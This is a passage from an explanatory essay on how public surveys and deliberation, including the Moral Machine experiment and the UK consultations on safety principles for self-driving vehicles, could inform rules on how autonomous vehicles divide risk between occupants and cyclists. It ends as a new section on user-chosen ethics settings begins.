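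People have better grounds for trusting a rule when they know who set it and why, and when someone has answered their objections. This narrower version of the argument mainly supports openness. None of the major surveys described below measured whether taking part made anyone trust AVs more.

### How far shared reasons can go

Brändle and Schmidt look for a middle position between Himmelreich and Keeling. They want moral reasons for a rule, but only reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept whatever their religion or philosophy. John Rawls, the American political philosopher on whom they draw, called this public reason. Their method has four steps:

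1. Find out which moral commitments citizens actually share, which is partly a job for social scientists.
2. Collect the commitments that bear on AVs and look for conflicts, such as between a right to mobility and the belief that nobody may impose a serious health risk on others.
3. Revise the commitments to remove the conflicts, treating none of them as untouchable.
4. Choose the most plausible overall set, and stay open to changing it.

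They apply this to an AV that changes course to protect a cyclist, even though doing so raises its risk of hitting an object. One reason to change course is to reduce harm, because a crash would probably injure the cyclist more than the AV's user. Another is fairness, because the AV's user creates much of the danger by travelling fast in a heavy vehicle. People with very different moral outlooks can accept both reasons.

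In the invented narrow-road example, though, passing close would reduce harm, while passing wide would be fairer to the cyclist. So the townspeople could agree on both principles and still not know which should take priority.

For societies that have too little in common to settle such questions, Brändle and Schmidt suggest a stopgap in which AVs follow roughly the same rules as human drivers and parliament can add to them by majority vote. They have reservations about this, because traffic law relies on ideas such as "anticipatory driving" that are hard to translate into software, and because AVs might be able to follow better rules than humans can. They also accept that a society might have good reason to refuse AVs altogether, for instance if people couldn't agree on how good a human driver an AV must match. They doubt that a society would hold the technology back, but the public has more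 power if it can refuse AVs than if it can only choose between types of them.

### Approving of a car and buying it

The early surveys on AV ethics asked people to judge crashes. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys between June and November 2015 and reported them in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. Bonnefon later worked on the European experts' report.

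In the first survey, 182 people considered an AV that could either sacrifice its one passenger or kill ten pedestrians, and 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. In the second survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians who would be saved.

The next two surveys asked about buying such a car. In one, 259 people imagined riding with another person, such as a family member. They rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the moral scale even when the other passenger was a family member. But when they rated how likely they were to buy each car, from 1 to 100, the median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them both and 50 for one that protected its passengers. In the other survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill the car's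 passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

Participants didn't want the government to close this gap. In the fifth survey, with 376 people, average support for legally requiring the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth, with 393 people, the median likelihood of buying an AV was 59 without regulation and 21 with a regulation requiring AVs to minimise casualties. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan warned that such a regulation could cost lives overall by delaying the adoption of AVs. They added that these attitudes came from the very beginning of a public debate and might not last.

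The purchase figures deserve little weight today because they are hypothetical answers about a product nobody could buy in 2015, and many people now ride in AVs they will never own. The moral judgements may not be stable either, since Suryana and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Liu and Liu in which participants favoured AVs that protect their occupants at all costs.

But the difference between people's answers in different roles has further support. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* compared people who took the perspective of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and found that perspective strongly affected what they wanted the AV to do. This is awkward for anyone who wants to read a tradeoff rule off a poll. The same person may give one answer as a citizen and another as a customer, and the pollster decides which of them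 to ask. (The gap is also the basis of an argument against letting owners choose the setting.)

### The Moral Machine

The three researchers then joined Edmond Awad and others to build a far larger survey. The Moral Machine website opened in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. Visitors saw an AV about to crash and chose which of two groups it should spare. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied nine factors:

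- humans or pets
- more people or fewer
- young or elderly
- people crossing legally or illegally
- high or low social status
- fit or less fit
- women or men
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

About 2.3 million people took part, according to Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*. They made 39.61 million decisions in 233 countries and territories.

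The researchers measured how much each feature changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over everything else in the scene. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Being young instead of elderly raised the chance of survival by 49 percentage points. This is a large effect, but it means that users still spared the older group in roughly one out of four such choices.

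The preferences also varied by region. The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their answers were. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster was mainly Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. Respondents in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for humans over pets than those in the other two, and a stronger preference for sparing women and the physically fit.

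In countries with more economic inequality, users more strongly preferred to spare people of high status. This is some evidence for the worry about popular prejudice, because a government that copied its citizens' answers could build existing inequality into its cars.

The researchers did not want governments to treat the results as final. The German Ethics Commission had rejected any distinction by age, despite respondents' strong preference for sparing the young. The researchers said that governments could reasonably do the same, but should be ready to explain their decision and should expect a strong backlash the first time an AV sacrifices children.

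"The Moral Machine Experiment" also acknowledges two limits. Visitors selected themselves, and among the 492,921 who filled in a questionnaire about their background, most were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The scenarios left out uncertainty about who everyone was and who would die.

The first limit matters less than one might expect for most of the results. Each preference went in the same direction for men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious users. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the US population, the effects also kept their direction and order, except for the preference between pedestrians and passengers. That preference was already weak, and it is the most relevant one for dividing risk between an AV's occupants and everyone else. The survey therefore provides little guidance on the narrow road, even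 with tens of millions of decisions.

### What happened when people could choose equality

Moral Machine users had to choose one group or the other. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested what people would do if they could decline to choose. Their main study used samples of 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons that roughly matched their countries' populations. About half the participants had only two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally.

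The forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine results. For instance, 87.7% chose to save women. But when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% preferred it to favouring either sex, and about 80% preferred it to favouring either children or elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about number.

In a further study, 993 Americans chose between two AVs. One considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, and the other also considered age, sex and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first.

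Awad and colleagues replied that the wording favoured equal treatment, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, although one could equally describe it as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had run another study with more neutral wording. Large majorities still chose equal treatment for sex (92.6%) and social status (84.7%). But on half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the main study, and 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

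The reply also contained unpublished Moral Machine data. After their 13 decisions, users could adjust a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and law-abiding pedestrians stayed strong. The preference for high status disappeared, and equal treatment became the most common answer. This test has its own bias, since each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, but the pattern was similar among people who had moved the slider for that factor.

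Across the different survey methods, people want to save more lives and, when given the option to say so, don't want AVs to consider social status. The results on age differ by method. Some people may want AVs to treat all ages equally as a general policy and still choose to save the child when they see a picture of one. They would have to decide which view they stand by, and neither questionnaire helped them do that.

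### New uses of old answers

Two papers from 2026 use the Moral Machine data in new ways. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* measures how far language models' choices are from the nine worldwide averages, and counts a shorter distance as better alignment with human preferences. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* treats 137 countries as voters to test a method of collective consent.

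*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses national scores to audit robots. On the preference for sparing more people, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. The scale runs from the weakest to the strongest national preference among 117 countries, so Japan's zero means that its preference was the weakest, not that Japanese users were indifferent to how many people were spared.

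All three use human responses from the original website for comparison, so they can't show whether opinion has changed since AVs became familiar in some cities. That data also has the same forced choice that Bigman and Gray criticised. It was reasonable to use the averages to start a discussion, but much less so to treat them as a definition of what humanity wants.

*Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* did collect new answers on a wider range of considerations, including psychological damage, moral responsibility and environmental harm. Physical harm and psychological damage carried the most weight. With only 89 participants, however, the study is better evidence that the method works than of what society prefers.

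### Behind a veil of ignorance

Surveys usually record opinions people already have. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tried to make people more impartial before they answered. They used Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Participants first considered what they would want if they had an equal chance of being each person affected. They then gave their own view of the case without that assumption.

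People who had done this exercise then made more utilitarian choices in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a real decision about whether to donate to a more or a less effective charity, and a policy decision about AVs. Huang and colleagues ruled out several other explanations, including anchoring (sticking close to a first answer) and the general effect of imagining other people's perspectives.

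In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, the same three researchers argue that these results further support consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their outcomes. They also recommend using the exercise in practice, including for the ethics of self-driving cars.

The practical claim is more convincing than the philosophical one, because an equal chance of being anyone already comes close to assuming that totals are what matter. On the narrow road, suppose that there is one occupant, and that you have an equal chance of being the cyclist or the occupant. Your risk of serious injury is

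close pass: (6 + 1) / 2 = 3.5 in a million

wide pass: (3 + 5) / 2 = 4 in a million

So you would choose the close pass, just as you would to minimise total injuries. But Rawls didn't let people behind the veil assume equal chances, and thought they would guard against ending up in the worst position. On the narrow road, that means limiting the worst individual risk, which favours the wide pass.

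Bruno and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, tested both versions with AV dilemmas. The veil affected people's moral reasoning, but its influence seemed to depend on the order in which they received information, and people made fewer utilitarian choices when they were personally involved. A facilitator could still use the exercise to get passengers thinking about cyclists. But the choice of version and the order of the facts may bias the result, so participants should probably try more than one version.

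### Testing preferences against ethical theory

Savulescu and colleagues propose a way to use public preferences without simply following them. They call it "collective reflective equilibrium in practice", after Rawls's idea that people should adjust their moral principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together.

In the first stage, analysts would screen the survey data and exclude answers that depend on wording, question order or a passing mood. They would also check that participants understood the question, had time to think and represented the whole population. In the second stage, citizens' juries would, where possible, compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. Policymakers would then continue this work, using the public's intuitions instead of their own.

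A widespread preference has a strong claim to shape policy if it fits most of the ethical theories considered, but it should have no influence if most of them reject it. Savulescu and colleagues illustrate this with utilitarianism, Kantian ethics (which forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others) and contractualism, which they take to favour the rules people would choose behind a veil of ignorance.

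| Preference | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Kantian | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | For | For | Against | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | For | For, if the age gap is large | Against | Needs more deliberation |
| Save women | Against | Against | Against | Rejected |
| Save people without disabilities | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps, for the most severe conditions | Against | Needs more evidence |

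This procedure handles the clearest cases well. It explains why a preference for saving women should not count, even though most people express it in a forced choice. When the theories disagree about a preference, Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method. In the later *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu writes that how to decide whether the theory or the intuition should give way is still "work to be done".

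Savulescu and colleagues also seem to have screened the preferences too leniently. They concluded that framing had probably not distorted the Moral Machine data much, because users gave similar answers whether they read written descriptions or saw only pictures. Adding an option to treat people equally is a far bigger change of format, and in Bigman and Gray's study it overturned nearly every preference based on personal features. The preference for saving more people survived that change, so by Savulescu and colleagues' standards it should have reached the second stage, but the preference for saving the young should have faced further tests first.

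The choice of theories is another problem. Two of the three theories support counting lives, so the procedure partly replaces a majority of voters with a majority of theories, and someone had to choose which theories to include. The procedure's clearest positive recommendation might also conflict with Germany's constitutional guarantee of human dignity.

### What a survey can bring to a deliberation

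Surveys reach far more people than a citizens' jury, so a jury of 30 can use one to check whether its members are unusual. Organisers can also use surveys to plan the agenda, giving little time to whether humans matter more than pets and much more to the choice between passengers and pedestrians, where preferences are weak and unstable. They can also show participants how much their answers depend on the wording by asking them the same question in several formats.

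Surveys could ask more useful questions than the famous ones did. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* points out that people can evaluate a principle more easily than a huge set of individual choices. A survey could therefore ask whether AVs should ever make one group of road users less safe than it is today. It could also ask about probabilities, as Krügel and Uhl did with their slider, which would be closer to everyday driving than the Moral Machine's questions were.

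Even an excellent survey would leave the moral question open. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* argues that an ethical theory misses relevant issues if it ignores what people care about, but that nobody can derive what an AV ought to do from people's answers alone. Someone still has to judge whether people have good reasons for their answers, and a percentage doesn't include those reasons. If 60% of a town preferred the wide pass, the other 40% might think that cyclists should accept more risk, or they might just be afraid of the ditch. A guard rail would satisfy only those afraid of the ditch, and the council would have to talk to residents to find out whether that was their concern.

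## What happened when members of the public deliberated about self-driving vehicles?

The British government has sought the public's views on AVs several times since 2018, most recently while drafting the safety standard that every AV in Great Britain will have to meet. People without technical training had plenty to say about how an AV should drive. But the organisers of the exercise most closely tied to an actual rule reported no task in which participants had to decide how much risk one person should bear to protect another.

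### What the Act requires

Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised AVs are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that British roads are safer with AVs than without them. Both aims concern overall safety, so AVs could achieve them while making one group of road users less safe.

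The minister must consult organisations that represent AV businesses, road users and the cause of road safety, and can choose which ones. Section 2 doesn't require the minister to consult individual members of the public. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement, and until it takes effect ministers can't authorise any AV under the Act. To revise the statement later, the minister must consult again, but the revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House votes against it, so a change that moved risk from one group to another could become official without a vote.

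### The call for evidence

The Department for Transport began with a call for evidence, which had 39 questions and ran from 10 June to 1 September 2025. It received 80 replies, 65 from organisations and 15 from individuals, according to its summary of responses, *Automated vehicles* (2026). Safety and road user groups sent 11, insurers nine, and vehicle or technology developers seven. No university or disability group replied.

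One question concerned how AVs distribute risk. Of the 59 respondents who answered it, 85% wanted the statement to include a principle of equality and fairness. Many wrote that every group of road users should become safer, because average risk could fall while one group's risk rose. The few opponents argued that the UN regulation already dealt with fairness, or that fairness had nothing to do with road safety. A couple of respondents thought AVs might have to treat some people, such as children, differently to protect them. Eighty replies, mostly from organisations, are a poor guide to public opinion, but the draft included this idea.

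### Six workshops on "careful and competent"

The Department for Transport commissioned DG Cities, Reed Mobility and DJS Research to run workshops on what ordinary people thought of the phrase "careful and competent". It published the results as *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026).

The researchers chose a large city (Leicester), a small one (Stirling) and a rural area (Acle and nearby villages in Norfolk). In each place they held one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers. In all, 45 drivers and 39 non-drivers took part. How people get around differs a good deal between the places. A third of households in Leicester have no car, while in Acle 57% of employed residents drive to work and only 3% take the bus.

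Each group met once. Participants talked about road safety, watched a video about AVs, questioned an expert and heard an explanation of the "careful and competent" benchmark. They then did three exercises: sorting driving scenarios, working through a journey to hospital, and sorting kinds of evidence that an AV is safe. They also filled in online surveys before and after the workshop, which included a question on whether the benchmark was reasonable for AVs.

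| | Before (87 people) | After (84 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

The number of supporters rose from 33 to 61, while the number of undecided people fell from 39 to 14 and the number of opponents from 15 to 9, so most of the new supporters had probably been undecided. The share who agreed that the same standard could apply to humans and AVs also rose, from about 55% to 89%.

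The 73% is best read as support for a standard well above average driving, and it leaves open whether the words in the Act guarantee one. During the workshops, facilitators showed a graph of driving quality that ran from dangerous driving up to careful and competent driving, with the average driver somewhere below the top. The researchers found that people accepted the benchmark only once they understood that it was higher than average. They acknowledge that the phrase "careful and competent" might have won less support without the graph. Even with the graph, people in Stirling disagreed about what the phrase meant. One thought that half of all drivers were careful and competent, and others wanted it to mean the top 5%.

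### What drivers and non-drivers wanted

Most of the drivers believed that the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. People mostly saw casualty statistics as confirming what they already thought. Those who trusted drivers considered the number killed or seriously injured proportionate to the amount of driving, while those who didn't considered it high. A few rural non-drivers changed their minds after seeing the figures, including one who connected them with the crashes reported almost daily on the nearby A47. Showing a group a table of expected injuries may therefore reinforce some people's views and change others'.

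The participants' wishes for AVs also show the beginnings of a disagreement about risk. Rural drivers wanted AVs to cross road markings when necessary for a safe manoeuvre, and not to be so cautious that they frustrated everyone else. Rural non-drivers wanted them to follow the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules, except to avoid an accident. Non-drivers in Stirling wanted AVs to drive more slowly than humans, and raised the problem of vehicles driving too close to cyclists.

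Drivers and non-drivers met separately, so they never had to answer one another. There are good reasons for separating them. A non-driver might well say less about bad driving in front of the Leicester participant who had been a driving instructor for 22 years. But public deliberation includes exchanging reasons with people who see the matter differently, and on this question the most important difference was between drivers and non-drivers. A second session with both groups could have allowed that exchange while still letting people speak freely in the first.

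No participant thought that companies should set the standard or judge their own performance. When asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety outcomes, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent human. One driver in Leicester expected companies to put all their effort into an impressive launch "to get people hooked" and then let standards slip.

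### Weighing one person's risk against another's

The web page for the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) says that deliberative methods give people time to "discuss trade-offs", but the published findings describe no discussion of a tradeoff between one person's safety and another's. Drivers in Leicester included "Manage moral decisions" in a long list of what AVs would need to do, but the researchers don't explain what the drivers meant. The session plan includes the hospital journey, but the researchers report no separate findings on it.

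When facilitators described a road incident, participants usually avoided such questions by concluding that a careful and competent driver would have prevented it. They also rarely accepted any excuse. This is a sensible way to judge a driver, and it resembles the European experts' proposal to judge an AV in a dilemma by what it did earlier. But it doesn't help with the narrow road, because the AV can wait behind the cyclist only for a while, and when it does pass, giving the cyclist more room increases the danger from the ditch.

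The research therefore can't show that the public supports any particular way of dividing risk between cyclists and occupants. This limit comes from the department's question, which was about a benchmark. A minister would be wrong to cite the 73% as public approval of how AVs treat cyclists.

In the invented example, passing wide prevents three serious injuries to cyclists per million passes and causes four more to occupants. A workshop facilitator could ask a mixed group of drivers and cyclists directly whether that exchange is acceptable, then raise the number of occupant injuries to six, then to ten, and record where people stop accepting it and why. The answers would be rough and would vary from group to group, but they would give a regulator some idea of what people consider a fair exchange, which a list of good driving habits can't do.

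### From the workshops to the draft

The draft statement came out on 17 June 2026 in a consultation paper, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). It has ten principles. Self-driving vehicles should

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. anticipate and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
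7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
8. interact safely with emergency services
9. operate only within the limits of their design
10. suit the territory where they drive.

The paper gives reasons for most of its choices, which makes it possible to see where the workshops mattered.

| Choice in the draft | What workshop participants said | Grounds the department gave |
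|---|---|---|
| Principles describe behaviour | They described good driving as behaviour, seldom as statistics | The workshops, similar replies to the call for evidence, and British and Dutch assessment methods |
| AVs must equal careful and competent drivers | Most accepted this as above average; some wanted more | Alignment with the UN regulation, no agreed measure of a higher standard, and the risk of delay |
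| No numerical target | One suggested having a number | Too little data from British roads, unreliable local collision records, and results that arrive after authorisation |
| No disproportionate extra risk for any group | No reported discussion of how to divide risk | Support in the call for evidence |
| No principle on explaining the vehicle's decisions | They wanted plain explanations and open data | Other parts of the regulatory framework would cover it |

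The participants most clearly influenced the draft's use of behaviours, but even there they mostly confirmed an existing approach, and the draft might well have looked the same without the workshops. Respondents to the call for evidence had already described careful driving in much the same terms. Britain's driving test agency and its vehicle approval agency had also adapted driving examiners' framework into a set of competencies for AVs.

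The participants had less influence on how high the standard was set. The Act allows a standard "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, so the public could have advised on which to choose. Some participants wanted the higher one, including a rural non-driver who suggested "excellent". The Department for Transport chose equivalence, largely because a higher standard would go beyond the UN rules and could delay AVs and their safety benefits. It also agreed with the industry that nobody had defined a measurable standard above careful and competent. The industry was right about that, but participants had complained that "careful and competent" was itself too vague to measure. If a regulator can't tell whether a vehicle is better than a careful and competent driver, it may also struggle to tell whether the vehicle is as good as one.

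The researchers had recommended using clear examples in the principles to show how an AV should behave in common manoeuvres and difficult situations. The draft has a few lines of explanation for each principle and no example as specific as overtaking a cyclist. Some drivers in Leicester had wanted to add a third word, "considerate", to the benchmark. Under Principle 7, AVs should be considerate around pedestrians, cyclists and others at greater risk, although the department doesn't attribute the word to those drivers.

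### What principle 6 allows

Principle 6 comes closest to a tradeoff rule. An AV should try to keep risk low for the people inside and outside it, without a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". If a safety risk arises, the AV should try to minimise the potential for harm.

The word "disproportionate" is open to interpretation. Suppose AVs cut serious injuries among car occupants by 40% but raise them among cyclists by 2%. The European experts' baseline rule would forbid this. The British consultation paper seems to rule it out too, since it says better road safety should not come at the expense of any group. But the principle itself prohibits only disproportionate increases, and a manufacturer could argue that 2% is small in proportion to the overall gain.

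A second problem is that the draft doesn't rank principles 6 and 7, which can conflict on the narrow road. Suppose human drivers pass close to cyclists there today. An AV that did the same would increase nobody's risk and would produce the fewest injuries overall, so a manufacturer could cite principle 6 in favour of passing close. Passing wide would protect the cyclist but increase the occupants' risk, and a cycling group could cite principle 7 in favour of it. The draft also doesn't specify whether a regulator should assess the increase in risk road by road or across all of a fleet's driving, where occupants would probably be much safer overall.

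The department rejected a numerical target partly because early AV fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results. Smaller groups, such as horse riders or wheelchair users, will produce even less data. At authorisation, officials will have to rely mainly on simulations, track tests and trials to judge whether an AV meets principle 6. An increase in harm to a small group might take years to show up, and then only if someone separates the incident data by type of road user, as several respondents to the call for evidence had requested. The Secretary of State must report on the performance of AVs every year, and that report would be an obvious place for this breakdown.

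The principle is still useful because it gives cyclists and pedestrians an argument that the two aims in the Act do not. But ministers and manufacturers will have to decide what "disproportionate" means, and so far nobody has asked a deliberating group of citizens to help.

### The consultation and the replies

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to a government press release carried in WiredGov's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). Anyone could respond, and the department told people they needed no technical expertise. It asked more than 30 questions, mostly about whether respondents agreed with each principle. One question asked whether the principles on safety for all and on other road users gave everyone sufficient protection. Respondents would have to work out what "disproportionate" permits before answering it.

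Professional and trade bodies did not have this difficulty. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation (CIHT, 2026) argued that AVs should do more than match careful drivers and should explicitly prioritise pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and users of e-scooters and similar vehicles. In MCIA's *Autonomous Vehicles*, the head of the motorcycle industry's trade association called motorcyclists "all too often the forgotten road user" in planning for AVs. ITS UK, the transport technology association, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but wanted clear definitions and objective metrics, much as the workshop participants had.

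The transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the final version of the principles would go to both Houses in 2027. The department expects the rest of the regulatory framework in the second half of that year.

Companies hope to carry paying passengers in London under a separate permit scheme. The government issues these permits, but Transport for London, the city's transport authority, must consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) proposes factors for the authority to consider, including road danger, congestion and accessibility, and calls for the government to hand over the licensing power as well. The committee doubted that safety results from American cities would apply in London and noted that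 the vehicles on trial are not accessible to wheelchair users.

The authority can refuse consent, which gives it more power than any workshop participant had. Its decision covers a whole service, so refusal is an imprecise way to influence how much room a vehicle leaves when passing. But the authority could use its guidance to require applicants to explain how their vehicles divide risk, and it could ask Londoners what answer they would accept.

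### The dialogue of 2018

Britain had already held a more thorough deliberation. In autumn 2018 the consultancy Traverse ran a dialogue for the Department for Transport and Sciencewise, a government-backed programme for involving the public in science policy. McCool (2019), in *CAV public acceptability dialogue*, describes how it worked. (CAV stands for connected and automated vehicle.)

| | Dialogue of 2018 | Research published in 2026 |
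|---|---|---|
| Participants | 158 | 84 |
| Locations | 5 | 3 |
| Sessions for each group | 3 | 1 |
| Composition of groups | Mixed by age, driving habits and other traits | Drivers and non-drivers apart |
| Experience of the technology | Rides or a simulator in 3 locations | None reported |
| Main subject | What would make AVs acceptable | The "careful and competent" benchmark |

The first session introduced the technology over one evening. The second lasted a full day and included discussions with specialists and scenarios about the future. In the third, which took half a day, participants discussed shared vehicles and wrote guiding principles for their location. They voted with personal keypads so that Traverse could track each person's views over time, and between sessions they kept journals of anything they came across about AVs. Attendance was 161 at the first session and 158 at the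 last, which suggests that people will give a lot of time to this subject if they are fed, paid and taken seriously.

The organisers' research questions listed 13 possible implications of AVs, including ethical concern about the decisions an AV makes in a collision. But the tradeoffs they planned to examine were between good and bad effects of the technology, such as giving up some privacy for a better journey. A person can make that kind of trade on their own behalf, but when a cyclist is put in more danger for a passenger's benefit, the cyclist bears the risk.

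The test rides in Leeds, Millbrook and Milton Keynes took place during the second session, which left less time for the scenarios and tradeoffs. Traverse recognised that being treated to a ride might also make people more positive about AVs, and it could compare these participants with those at the two locations without rides.

The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation's *Public reluctant over shared driverless cars* (2019) reported that participants were generally positive about the likely effects of AVs, didn't expect them to be common for two or three decades, and were often reluctant to give up owning a car. According to the trade publication TransportXtra, an independent evaluation found some effects on policy but suggested that future projects could be linked more closely to the decisions policymakers had to make. The 2026 research did this by feeding into a particular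 document within months, but each group had only one session.

### Seeking acceptance or seeking advice

An obvious criticism of these exercises is that the government wants people to accept AVs and has organised the conversation accordingly. There is a fair amount of evidence for it in the official documents:

- The 2018 dialogue had "public acceptability" in its title, and its last session dealt with "barriers and solutions".
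- The *Future roads public dialogue* (2019), on road technologies more generally, set out to explore "potential barriers and enablers to uptake".
- In 2022 the department commissioned another series of large public events, the Great Self-Driving Exploration. The Department for Transport's *Great self driving exploration* calls public understanding and acceptability vital for meeting its goals.
- The foreword to the 2025 call for evidence, the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence*, promotes AVs as a way to keep Britain "a global AI superpower".
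- The 2026 workshops had to establish how far the safety principles reassured people, and the researchers went on to recommend market testing of messages and work to build "local buy-in".

Organisers who design a discussion to win acceptance of AVs tend to treat objections as barriers to remove. If a cyclist says that AVs pass too close, the organisers may look for a better way to explain why the distance is safe, when the cyclist wanted more room. Policymakers can also choose topics that matter more to them than to the public. *Public Views on Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, a British working paper, found that people's priorities for AVs differ from those of policymakers and developers.

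The organisers can reasonably reply that most people know little about AVs, so a survey would mainly record first impressions. McCool explains that several of the 2018 dialogue's aims required a deliberative approach because participants needed information before they could have a meaningful discussion. A government can also legitimately ask what would make a technology acceptable, since the answer may be a stricter rule. The researchers reported unwelcome results too. In 2026 they wrote that participants distrusted AV companies, found the government's benchmark vague and, in several groups, would not ride in an automated bus until they had seen more data.

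Whether participants could have changed anything important is a better test than the organisers' motives, and those in the 2026 workshops had limited room to do so. Parliament had enacted the words "careful and competent" two years earlier, after a consultation in which 56% of respondents favoured a similar standard and 39% opposed it. Participants who preferred "safe and competent" were too late to change the wording. They could still influence how the government explained the phrase and whether it set the bar higher, but on the second point the department openly gave more weight to international alignment and speed. This was closer to advice on presentation than to public influence over a rule, and it would be misleading to say that the public set the standard.

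### What makes a good deliberation difficult

Time is probably the scarcest resource. The 2026 researchers found that people often struggled with the subject until someone had answered their specific questions, such as what an AV would do in heavy snow. A group that meets once may spend most of the session on such questions and never reach the ethics. The 2018 dialogue had time for both, but it was much larger, with 475 individual attendances over its 15 workshops, compared with 84 in 2026. Each location also needed four facilitators, outside specialists and payments to participants. Running something similar for every important tradeoff rule would be expensive, so a government would have to pick the few that matter most.

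The small number of participants limits the conclusions, though more people would not automatically make a better discussion. Neither Traverse nor the 2026 researchers claimed that their participants represented the country. The 2026 study couldn't reliably compare groups such as cyclists with everyone else, so the researchers recommended a larger, representative study. For a question about passing distances, it would make sense to invite more cyclists than their share of the population, so that one or two people didn't have to speak for all of them.

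Recruitment methods can skew who takes part. An invitation that mentions self-driving cars may attract enthusiasts, so Traverse said only that its dialogue was about "the future of transport". It still suspected that its participants were more interested in transport than most people. In Norfolk, the 2026 researchers found only 11 non-drivers, one short of their minimum, because people in the villages saw the journey to a venue in Norwich as a barrier. Villagers who don't drive have the fewest ways to travel and are among the people AVs are supposed to help. Online surveys are an obstacle for people without internet access, a group the rural non-drivers themselves worried about. Holding the workshop in the village hall and providing paper forms would be cheap remedies.

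Written consultation seems to have reached some of these groups even less well. No disability group answered the 2025 call for evidence, so the department had to rely on others to raise problems such as whether an AV would recognise a wheelchair user. Inviting disabled people to a workshop and paying for their travel would be more reliable than waiting for an organisation to answer the call's 39 questions.

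Framing is harder to fix, because any explanation of AVs has to begin with some facts rather than others. In 2026, participants learned about casualties on British roads and the technical abilities of AVs, and by the end they increasingly saw AVs as a net benefit to safety. The researchers add that no workshop group expected AVs to make the roads less safe. That may be a reasonable conclusion from the evidence, but it may also reflect what the organisers showed them. It is hard to know without a comparison group that also heard from a sceptic. Traverse asked an oversight group and a specialist group to review its materials for bias, which is a sensible precaution. A group discussing tradeoff rules should also hear from people who would lose under each option, such as an injured cyclist and a passenger whose car ended up in a ditch.

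The choice of organiser may also matter. DG Cities, which helped run the 2026 workshops, had earlier worked with the AV company Oxbotica on a series of trials. DG Cities' *Endeavour Community Report* lists the trials' aims as validating the technology, proving that a trial could be set up quickly, and engaging the public. The Great Self-Driving Exploration had University College London and Aurrigo, which makes self-driving vehicles, as partners. Such firms have expertise and vehicles that organisers need, and there is no sign that either firm distorted the results. But the 2026 participants distrusted evidence from companies that profit from AVs, so they might reasonably want to know who helped arrange their discussion.

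## Should each user choose how the vehicle weighs lives?

The British workshops looked for one standard that every AV would have to meet. Supporters of personal ethics settings would instead let owners or passengers choose their own tradeoff rule. Some opponents want the state to mandate one setting, and others think AVs should have no ethics settings. A setting that weighs the passenger's life against other people's could affect everyday driving, such as how much room an AV leaves a cyclist, as well as dilemmas.

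### The case for leaving it to the user

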